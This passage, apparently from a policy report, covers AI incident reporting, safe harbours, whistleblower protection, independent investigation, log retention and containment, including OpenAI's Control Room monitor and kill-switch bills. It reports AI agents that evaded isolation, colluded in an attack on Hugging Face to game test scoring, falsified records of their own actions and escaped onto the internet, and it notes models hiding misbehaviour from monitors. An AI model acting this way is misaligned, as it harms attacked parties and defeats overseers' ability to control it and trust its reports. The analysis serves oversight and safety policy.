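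Companies also cannot count on the law to last. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reports that it has lapsed several times in two years and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. A House bill published on 8 December would extend it as part of a measure to fund the government until 19 March. Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirms that a stopgap restored them until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Paul will soon lose the chair of the relevant committee, which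 may make renewal easier.

Short extensions of legal protection do little to encourage candid reporting, because a lawyer deciding whether to let a client share information needs to know what protection will apply if somebody sues, possibly years later.

### A pilot scheme and the choice of recipient

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, alongside mandatory reporting of near misses and rules on which data developers must preserve. The combination makes sense because, when the law already requires a report, a safe harbour can reward a company for sending it early and including embarrassing details.

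A pilot would also produce evidence, which AI safe harbours currently lack. The delay between detection and reporting and the share of reports that led another developer to change something would be more informative measures of success than the number of reports, which companies could inflate with trivial cases.

Who receives the reports would matter as much as the legal terms. Pilots would not confess to the FAA even when it promised leniency, and AI companies may be just as wary of the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who has threatened them with export controls. The obvious alternative is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the government's AI testing centre, which has no power to fine developers. A company might still reasonably doubt that a confession to the centre would stay there. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export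 controls, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

None of these bodies is both expert and independent of enforcement, as NASA is. Congress could create that independence with a law that, like the FAA's rule, bars enforcement agencies from using the reports.

### When the reporter is not the wrongdoer

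The aviation scheme covers honest mistakes but excludes crimes. Copying its wording for AI would exclude almost every misuse incident, because fraud, hacking and blackmail are crimes. Control incidents fit the wording much better, since nobody intended them.

The exclusion exists because the person filing an aviation report may have committed the crime. Reports of AI misuse usually come from a developer whose customer committed the crime, so protection should depend on the reporter's own conduct. Under such a rule, the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign would get no protection. Anthropic would be protected for honestly reporting how its safeguards failed, but not if it had knowingly let the campaign continue to keep a paying customer.

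Bank reporting is a better precedent than aviation. US law protects a bank from being sued by its customer for reporting a suspicious transaction, but it does not excuse the bank's own failure to control money laundering. A developer needs similar protection when it gives the police a user's name and conversations, since the user might sue for defamation or breach of privacy. This immunity seems easy to justify if the developer had good grounds for suspicion, but it would be dangerous without that condition because detectors flag many innocent people.

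Immunity for the developer's own carelessness is much more contentious. Such carelessness ranges from an inadvertent gap in a safeguard, which is close to a pilot's honest mistake, to a decision to release a model after staff had warned that fraudsters could exploit it. Many cases will fall in between, such as a company that knew of a weakness and scheduled the repair for the following month. A fixed test, such as whether a senior manager had received a written warning, would be easier to apply than "good faith", but companies might respond by discouraging written warnings.

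Anonymity also works less well for AI developers than for pilots. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers of a report on the Hugging Face attack would have recognized OpenAI even with its name removed. In misuse cases, the police also need the suspect's identity, which NASA's method would destroy. A workable scheme could split the report in two. Police would receive the evidence about the suspect, including names, while a safety body would receive the account of what failed and share the lesson with other developers.

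### Impunity, secrecy and reports as a shield

Critics of safe harbours worry most that companies will escape punishment. The aviation scheme limits this risk by refusing to protect deliberate violations and denying the waiver to anyone with a recent violation on record. An AI scheme could copy both limits. But pilots are also careful because they are on the aircraft, an incentive no statute can reproduce. The managers of an AI company rarely share the danger with the people their product harms, so their caution has to depend more on fear of liability. This is a good reason to make an AI safe harbour narrower than aviation's and to keep the duty to repair, as the December memo does.

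Confidentiality is harder to justify when an incident has victims. NASA can keep its reports anonymous partly because its system excludes accidents, so there is seldom an injured person waiting for an explanation. AI misuse often does harm someone, and if the only good account of a fraud is in a confidential file, the safe harbour helps future victims by withholding evidence from present ones. Legislators can reduce this conflict by protecting the report but not the underlying facts, so that a company could not hide a log from a court by attaching it to a confidential report. The company should also have to tell affected people promptly, whatever it has filed with the government. Victims would still lose some evidence, because an engineer's frank analysis may be the most useful document in the file, and it is also the one that most needs protection if anyone is to write it. How victims obtain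 evidence in a dispute is a question for the design of mediation.

Companies might also file reports purely for protection. Pilots already do this, and it does little harm, because NASA learns about the hazard whatever the pilot's motive. A large company could do more damage by reporting early and vaguely, then claiming immunity for everything that later emerged. It could also wait to report until a journalist called. The scheme should therefore protect only what the company disclosed and require it to correct and complete the report. It should also set a short deadline from the date of discovery, like the ten days allowed in aviation. Perhaps it should deny protection once the company knows that someone else is about to reveal the incident, which would be stricter than aviation's rules.

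The case for a limited safe harbour seems good for near misses and for warnings about attackers, because the public gains information and few victims lose a claim. The case is weak for incidents that have seriously hurt someone. Those are more likely to come to light anyway, and the law should require companies to report them without offering legal protection in return.

### Protection for staff and outside researchers

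A safe harbour encourages a company to report an incident, while whistleblower law protects employees who report one when the company will not. The two work together because the risk of a whistleblower raises the chance that an unreported incident will be discovered, which gives the company more reason to report. In the earlier example, if potential whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, the company would report even without a safe harbour.

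AI companies have had considerable power to keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet illegal.

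California's SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. Frontier developers may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The danger does not have to be illegal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

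These protections are narrow, especially for misuse. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The protections do not cover contractors, who often review abusive content for technology companies. The catastrophic-risk threshold also excludes most frauds. To be protected, an investigator who believed the company was ignoring a $28 million dating scam would have to show that the company itself had broken some law.

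European law protects more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can go straight to an authority, and in some circumstances to the press, such as when the authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. However, they must reasonably believe that what they report reveals a breach, so a report about a dangerous but lawful decision may not be protected, a gap the 2024 letter described.

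A developer cannot dismiss people outside the company, but it can close their accounts or sue them, so they need protection too. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend safe harbours for third-party evaluators alongside whistleblower protection, because both can reveal information that developers do not disclose. The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, preceded SB 53, but the Act's whistleblower provisions do not cover these researchers. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with fraud has to act rather like a fraudster, so the protection would need conditions, such as using only test accounts and promptly reporting any weakness to the developer.

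## Independent investigation after an incident

A company that reports an incident is describing its own failure, and outsiders cannot tell whether the description is complete. An independent investigator can check it. Aviation has had independent investigators since the 1940s, and they get candid evidence partly because they do not assign blame. AI has no permanent body to do this. The fullest outside investigation so far, of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

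### Causes and blame in aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of accident investigations and requires states to keep them separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. States must also keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings, unless a competent authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

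The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based, may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the relevant documents and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with fewer rights. The lead country must send the others a preliminary report within 30 days. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

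In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. It can subpoena witnesses and records, enter premises, take custody of wreckage and hold public hearings. It cannot fine anyone or order a repair, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the regulator. Plaintiffs may not use the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can obtain the underlying facts. Airlines, manufacturers and unions supply experts to the investigation but may not send lawyers or insurers. Because these groups have an interest in the result, the Board's own staff write the analysis.

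The NTSB took about a year to investigate the midair collision over Washington on 29 January 2025. It issued urgent recommendations that March, held a three-day hearing in the summer and finished with a public meeting. Its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, which are not legally binding. In July 2026, the Board's chair was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

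The Board can apply pressure by publicly tracking every recommendation. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation, and the Board keeps it open until it is satisfied or gives up. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, in April 2026 the Board closed three recommendations from 2023 after the manufacturer De Havilland Canada had, among other changes, revised a maintenance manual so that mechanics would not reuse a certain lock ring.

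### When the crash may be a crime

If investigators suspect sabotage or a hijacking, Annex 13 requires them to inform the security authorities immediately. Under US law, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) takes over the lead from the NTSB once the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The NTSB can continue its own work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI ran the investigation with technical help from the NTSB, and a separate commission later examined why the country's defences had failed.

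Aviation investigations rarely need the exception for intentional harm, but AI misuse would trigger it almost every time. The police would then look for the culprit and might have little interest in why a safeguard failed or whether other companies have the same weakness, so a safety investigation has to run alongside theirs. Police and safety investigators will compete for evidence, and a developer's engineers may stop talking to the safety investigators if prosecutors can read the interview notes.

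### What an AI investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

- system factors, which the agent carries from one use to the next, such as its training data, its learning method, its standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the software that connects the model to its tools
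- contextual factors, which belong to the particular situation, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access to tools or false information
- cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts

An agent's cognitive error is the last in the series of causes behind an incident, and usually the easiest to see. To find out what led to the error, Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases seldom contain any of this. The EU's code of practice asks developers for a root-cause analysis, but the draft that Ezell and colleagues examined did not explain how to conduct one.

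Suppose a thief poses as a payment company's customer, persuades the company's support chatbot to change the email address on the customer's account, and then empties the account. Under the framework, this incident could have several causes, and different organisations hold the evidence for them.

| Type of factor | Possible cause | Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The standing instructions did not mention identity checks | Instructions and their past versions | Payment company |
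| System | Training rewarded the model for going along with customers | Training records and the model itself | Developer |
| Contextual | The account software accepted the change without a second check | Tool permissions and records | Payment company |
| Contextual | The thief supplied stolen personal details | Conversation log | Payment company, then police |
| Cognitive | The model noticed a discrepancy but accepted the excuse | The model's written reasoning | Developer or payment company |

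The NTSB does not accept "pilot error" as a full explanation for a crash. In January 2026, its chair called human error a symptom of deeper failures, "a consequence, not a cause." An investigator who took the same approach to AI misuse would not stop at "the thief fooled the chatbot" but would look for the failures that allowed it.

Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can also repeat the event. In a hypothetical test, they run the thief's conversation 200 times with the original set-up, and the chatbot changes the address 62 times (31%). With better instructions, it does so 14 times in 200 (7%). When the account software requires a code from the customer's phone, the chatbot never changes the address. The instructions clearly mattered, but the company should repair the account software first. Investigators need many runs because a model can respond differently to the same words.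 They also need the same version of the model, which the developer may since have replaced.

Investigators need to be more cautious with a model's written reasoning. It can reveal a plan outright, as when an OpenAI agent decided to cheat on a test by skipping part of it. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models penalised for such thoughts learned to hide their misbehaviour, so an innocent-looking record does not rule it out.

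The framework is less suited to misuse cases in which the user directs the agent. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did much of what its operators wanted, so its error was failing to recognise their purpose. Investigators can use the framework to explain why the model helped, but not to establish who the operators were or why they chose their targets.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a control incident, not misuse, but it led to the first serious trial of outside investigation at a frontier developer. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents the results. OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models, worth roughly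 $400,000.

The three investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI at first gave them only about 285 of the agent records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but provided a much broader set after the investigators pointed out that the first was incomplete.

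Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated program would score their test. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the agent records contained false entries. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The investigators saw no successful attempt to alter records afterwards but could not rule one out.

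OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement listed seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded some of the first things a regulator or a victim would ask about: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

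The investigators could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of repeat test described above. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to rely on the company to supply the data they requested. They tested the data's completeness by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

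The investigators used AI agents as analysts because there was more evidence than three people could read in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes did not catch for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. The NTSB would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement. Using another developer's model would at least have removed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to give it access to the records.

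The table compares the terms with those of an NTSB investigation.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The Board, under its statute | OpenAI and the investigators |
| Who sets the scope | The Board | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| How investigators get evidence | Subpoenas and custody of wreckage | Requests to OpenAI |
| Who controls publication | The Board, with legal limits on trade secrets | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
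| What follows | Recommendations that the Board tracks | No formal follow-up |

OpenAI appears to have made sparing use of its right to redact. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. But it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report.

More worryingly, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* says that its investigators were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness is to their credit, but any investigator who depends on invitations will feel the same pressure. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for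 "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if necessary.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check them.

### Should investigation be compulsory?

GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried out the repairs and shared the lessons across the industry. The EU's current rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons. CSET had already proposed an independent investigation agency in 2024. In November 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to create a review board for cyber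 and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up in 2022. The board examined how Chinese hackers had got into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. In 2024 it concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. So a board can learn about the victim's defences from a deliberate attack without catching the attackers. But this board had no subpoena power, some of its members worked for technology companies, and the Trump administration dismissed all of them in January 2025. A new board would need a statute that protects its members from being dismissed in this way.

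The body that investigates an incident should probably be separate from the one that approves models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Those evaluators would know the systems well, but after an incident they might have to explain why they had approved the model.

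The best objection to letting investigators compel evidence is that companies might respond through lawyers instead of cooperating. OpenAI's staff volunteered data that a narrowly worded subpoena might have missed. Aviation suggests that an investigator can have both legal power and voluntary cooperation, since companies that help the NTSB know it can compel them if they stop.

Trade secrets are a reason to restrict what investigators publish, but not what they can see. The NTSB sees manufacturers' confidential designs and can publish them only in limited circumstances, such as to protect health and safety after notifying the company. An AI board could work the same way, and its members would need rules against moving straight to a competitor. The board should also limit what it publishes about a successful attack, because a full account could help someone repeat it. A public report can explain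 that a company gave an agent too much authority without describing how the attacker exploited it.

Cost depends on how many cases the board takes. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* refers to more than 1,300 new domestic cases and over 450 foreign ones, most of which get far less attention than the Washington collision did. An AI board could likewise leave most frauds to the police, review some of them in batches, and save full investigations for incidents that caused severe harm or came close. METR's work took three people six days on site, plus the $400,000 in computing. Even ten times that would be a small expense for a frontier developer. A ten-person company that deploys someone else's model could not afford it, so funding the board through a levy on frontier developers would be fairer than billing whoever had the incident.

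The case for compulsory investigation of the most serious incidents seems strong. The main gaps in the Hugging Face investigation came from the terms OpenAI agreed to, and a statute could close those gaps. It would help less with the amount of data.

### Keeping the logs

Even an investigator with full legal powers can fail if the evidence is gone. Microsoft never established how the hackers in the 2023 email intrusion obtained a crucial digital key, partly because it had not kept logs that might have shown this. The forum proposal *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* therefore recommends that a response team spend the first six hours securing logs and recording model versions, before anyone settles on an explanation.

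An investigation that relies on logs works only if the logs still exist when somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip its model had sent to police, and about seven months to find the January break-in. If it had routinely deleted its test records after 30 days, it would have lost the records of both incidents, and a 90-day limit would have saved only those of the tip.

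GovAI wants the law to specify what frontier developers must preserve. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require them to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, a software vendor's newsletter, describes an unrelated industry framework, also called SAFE, with nine categories of evidence, including prompts, tool use, permissions and human approvals. The newsletter points out that an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may never count as an incident. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice must already keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That requirement does not help if the ordinary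 logs disappear before anyone recognises the incident.

Storing records of AI conversations and agent runs is cheap for a company that can train a frontier model. Ten million conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each come to 18 terabytes over 90 days, which would cost about $360 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Agents produce far more text, so keeping a million long runs a day for the same period, at 20 megabytes each, would cost about $36,000 a month. These figures are illustrative, and securing and searching the archive would cost more than storing it.

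Privacy is the serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and nearly all of them are innocent. When a US court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve even deleted ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case, the company fought the order on privacy grounds, and the general duty to preserve conversations ended that September. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that privacy is a greater obstacle to monitoring individual queries than to monitoring a model's training, and that the law on this lags behind the technology.

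A retention rule could set different periods for different records. Developers could keep complete records of their own tests for several years, since these contain few customer secrets. They could keep ordinary conversations briefly and records from flagged accounts for longer, and they would have to preserve everything relevant once they suspected an incident. Investigators could open customers' records only for a specific case. They would miss some slow, careful misuse, because developers would delete the records before anyone flagged it. That seems better than archiving everyone's conversations for years.

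### One wreck or many logs

A plane crash is hard to overlook and usually leaves its wreckage in one area, along with two legally required recorders built to survive the impact. An AI misuse incident may have no obvious site. In the dating-app fraud, one developer might hold the conversations that produced the profiles, another those that produced the messages, banks the payment records, and the police the victims' statements. An investigator would have to obtain all of these records and match their timestamps and account names before the shortest retention period ran out.

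More reliable attribution of agents, which GovAI has called for, would help with some investigations. If agents identified themselves when they visited a website, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip without waiting for Anthropic. A criminal would remove the label, so attribution is more useful for control incidents than for misuse.

Unlike pilots, who normally want crash investigators to learn what went wrong, people who misuse AI plan to deceive investigators. They use false names and stolen accounts, and may leave evidence that points to somebody else. Investigators therefore have to check each log against a second source, such as a victim's own network records. The false entries in the Hugging Face records suggest that investigators now also need to check what agents write about themselves.

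If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer may have no log for an investigator to request. The investigator must then work from whatever reached the victims, which may explain how the attack got through their defences but not which model the attacker used. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling how people use models and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

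## Containing an incident in the first hours and days

Outside investigators usually arrive after the worst is over. In the first hours, the people who notice an incident have to stop the harm before they understand it. The nuclear industry learned to plan for this after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when operators misread the state of a reactor and cut back its cooling water. US regulators then made plants rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as overheating, so that operators could protect the reactor without first diagnosing the fault. Similarly, an AI developer can suspend an account being used to attack a hospital before it knows who is using it.

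### Triage and the person in charge

Containment starts with triage, in which staff decide whether an alert is genuine and how urgently to act. In misuse cases, the urgency depends largely on whether the harm is still growing, so a scam that ended last month can wait until morning but an intruder inside a hospital's network cannot. Developers make this judgement for their own services, and banks and hospitals make it for their own systems. They can all overreact, because most alerts are false, or miss a real attack, because a careful attacker looks like an ordinary customer.

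Even a correct judgement won't contain an incident if the system for acting on it fails. In a control incident on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

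Someone also has to be in charge of the response. Californian fire services learned this in 1970, when agencies fighting a series of huge wildfires could not coordinate their crews. They then developed the incident command system, which puts everyone at the scene under one command, whichever agency they work for. An AI company needs an incident lead with similar authority over engineers, lawyers and press officers, and written permission to suspend accounts without calling a meeting.

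This arrangement fails when an incident involves several organisations. In a dating-app fraud, the developer, the app store and the bank may each have a competent lead, but nobody directs all three. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a May workshop attended by more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

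### Saving evidence and cutting off access

The lead's next two tasks, stopping the harm and preserving evidence, can conflict. Investigators need logs, model versions and account records, but the quickest way to stop the harm may destroy some of them. A developer can usually avoid this by freezing an account, rather than deleting it, and copying the records at the same time. Deployers and victims should do the same with their own systems. A hospital that wipes and reinstalls its infected computers may get its wards working sooner but lose the only trace of how the intruder got in.

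Developers can refuse a single request, suspend one or more accounts, switch off a feature such as web browsing, or withdraw a whole model. A deployer can do the same only within its own product.

The narrow measures cause little disruption but are easy to get round, since a criminal can open another account or switch to another company's model. Closing one account also warns the rest of the group. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them during the ten-day investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign, so some of the attackers may have known they had been detected while others were still at work. If Anthropic had waited to close every account at once, it might have caught more of the group, but the attackers would have had more time to harm their victims.

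Suspension also doesn't take away what the attacker already has. Stolen passwords still work, and malware that a model helped write keeps running on the victim's computers. The people at risk therefore need a warning as soon as the developer knows who they are.

### Warnings, public statements and restarts

A developer can often work out the targets from the attacker's requests. It can contact a company's security team directly, but private victims are harder to warn because a message about stolen money from an unfamiliar AI company looks like another scam. The bank or the police can deliver the warning more credibly. The usual mistake is to delay the warning until a technical review is complete, as Anthropic did before it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip from its model. The developer can instead give an early warning and state which parts are uncertain.

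If nobody can identify the people at risk individually, the company or a public authority can warn them through a public statement. The statement should explain how people can protect themselves, such as by ignoring calls from a certain number. It can do harm if officials name a culprit too early or the company describes a successful attack in enough detail for others to copy.

Before restarting a suspended service, the developer has to check that the original attack no longer works. It can then restore access to a few users, monitor their activity and widen access in stages. OpenAI has set stricter conditions for control incidents. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model escaped in September and resumed on 1 October, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Stan reports that OpenAI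 also decided never to resume training the escaped model. After misuse, a restart can fail even if the repaired service blocks the old method, because the same person may return with a new one.

### The ten US practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA arranges ten voluntary practices in five stages. The agencies wrote it for control incidents, but much of it would also help with misuse.

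| Stage | What the agencies recommend | Use against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach, decide on responses in advance, run drills | Drills and planned responses carry over; limits on agents carry over in part |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and secure the monitors | Carries over in part, because a criminal's agent may do exactly what its user expects |
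| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence, shut down the activity | Carries over, but the user remains free |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before agents resume | Carries over in part, because the culprit may come back |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, inform the public | Carries over, with the police as an extra recipient |

The preparation stage is the most detailed. Agents should have only the access that their task requires, and their network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, which should limit it to a short list of approved addresses if possible. The agencies recommend running agents on machines that the company discards after a single use. They tell companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points in their surroundings. Companies should also write a policy setting out the response to each foreseeable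 scenario, and use software to enforce it. Such a policy would also help with misuse, because a night-shift employee could suspend a suspected fraud ring's accounts under a rule that managers had already approved.

The limits on access are harder to transfer from test agents to customers' agents. A developer can keep its own test agents off the internet, but customers pay for agents that can browse, send messages and change files. The developer can still restrict these powers for new or unverified accounts, though this also restricts honest newcomers.

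Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims of AI agents dangerously exposed. One of its ten practices is for companies to coordinate with affected parties, but this is voluntary, so victims cannot insist on it.

NIST's general manual, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, covers cybersecurity incidents. The institute's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans for separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction that would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. Until these appear, an American company that discovers a fraud ring has to adapt a manual for runaway agents or one for hacked networks.

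### The 35-second limit

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that should prevent a repeat of the September delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, and that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, explains the steps:

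1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software checks whether it still has permission, and refuses.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI wants to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This design is sensible because an attacker cannot keep a job running by disabling Control Room.

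In the September incident, about 162 minutes passed between the agent's first successful query and the end of the run. With Control Room, and a monitor that paused the job as soon as the alert went off, the total would have been under 13 minutes. If the monitor had only raised an alert and staff had taken two hours to decide, the total would have been over two hours, because the 35 seconds do not include detection or deliberation.

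The 35-second figure is credible as a description of how the system should work, because the source of the delay is specific and OpenAI can measure it easily. But the figure comes only from OpenAI, which has published no outside test of the system under attack. It also covers research jobs, while most misuse happens on public services. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking public services offline, but gives no time limit. For an automated attack, 35 seconds is a long time. At three requests a second, a pace similar to the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, an attacker could make about 100 more requests before the model stopped.

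Stopping a public model everywhere is even harder. Experts cited by Stan point out that large models run in data centres around the world, that these are built to keep running if any one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of them.

### What authorities can order

When a company cannot or will not act, a government may want to restrict the model itself. The EU has a law for this purpose, while the United States has so far relied on export controls.

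Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. National authorities have similar powers over most other AI systems that present a risk. They can give a company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall a system, and can restrict it themselves if the company fails to act.

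In the United States, the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline in June 2026, three days after one of them launched. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5, a public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

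| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | Export controls |
| Who acts | Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | Commerce Department |
| What it can order | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | An end to access by foreign nationals without a licence |
| Company's chance to respond first | Normally at least ten working days, but less or none in an emergency | None reported in June 2026 |
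| Use against a frontier model | No known case | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

The American route was faster, but it is poorly suited to misuse. Export controls govern who receives a technology, so they cannot easily be used against a fraudster in Ohio. The EU's powers suit the problem better, and the company usually gets a hearing, but nobody knows how quickly the Commission would use them in an emergency. Most misuse calls for closing particular accounts, and neither power is designed for that.

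The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed by members of Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises the bill's definition as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, this might include misuse, since developers don't intend their models to help criminals. But Lieu presents the bill as a response to models that have "gone rogue", so a company would have a good argument that it doesn't cover misuse by people.

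The bill is not yet law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who is about to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That same month, according to Stan, California's governor ordered officials to work towards such a switch at state level and test it periodically.

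### The cost of a wrong shutdown

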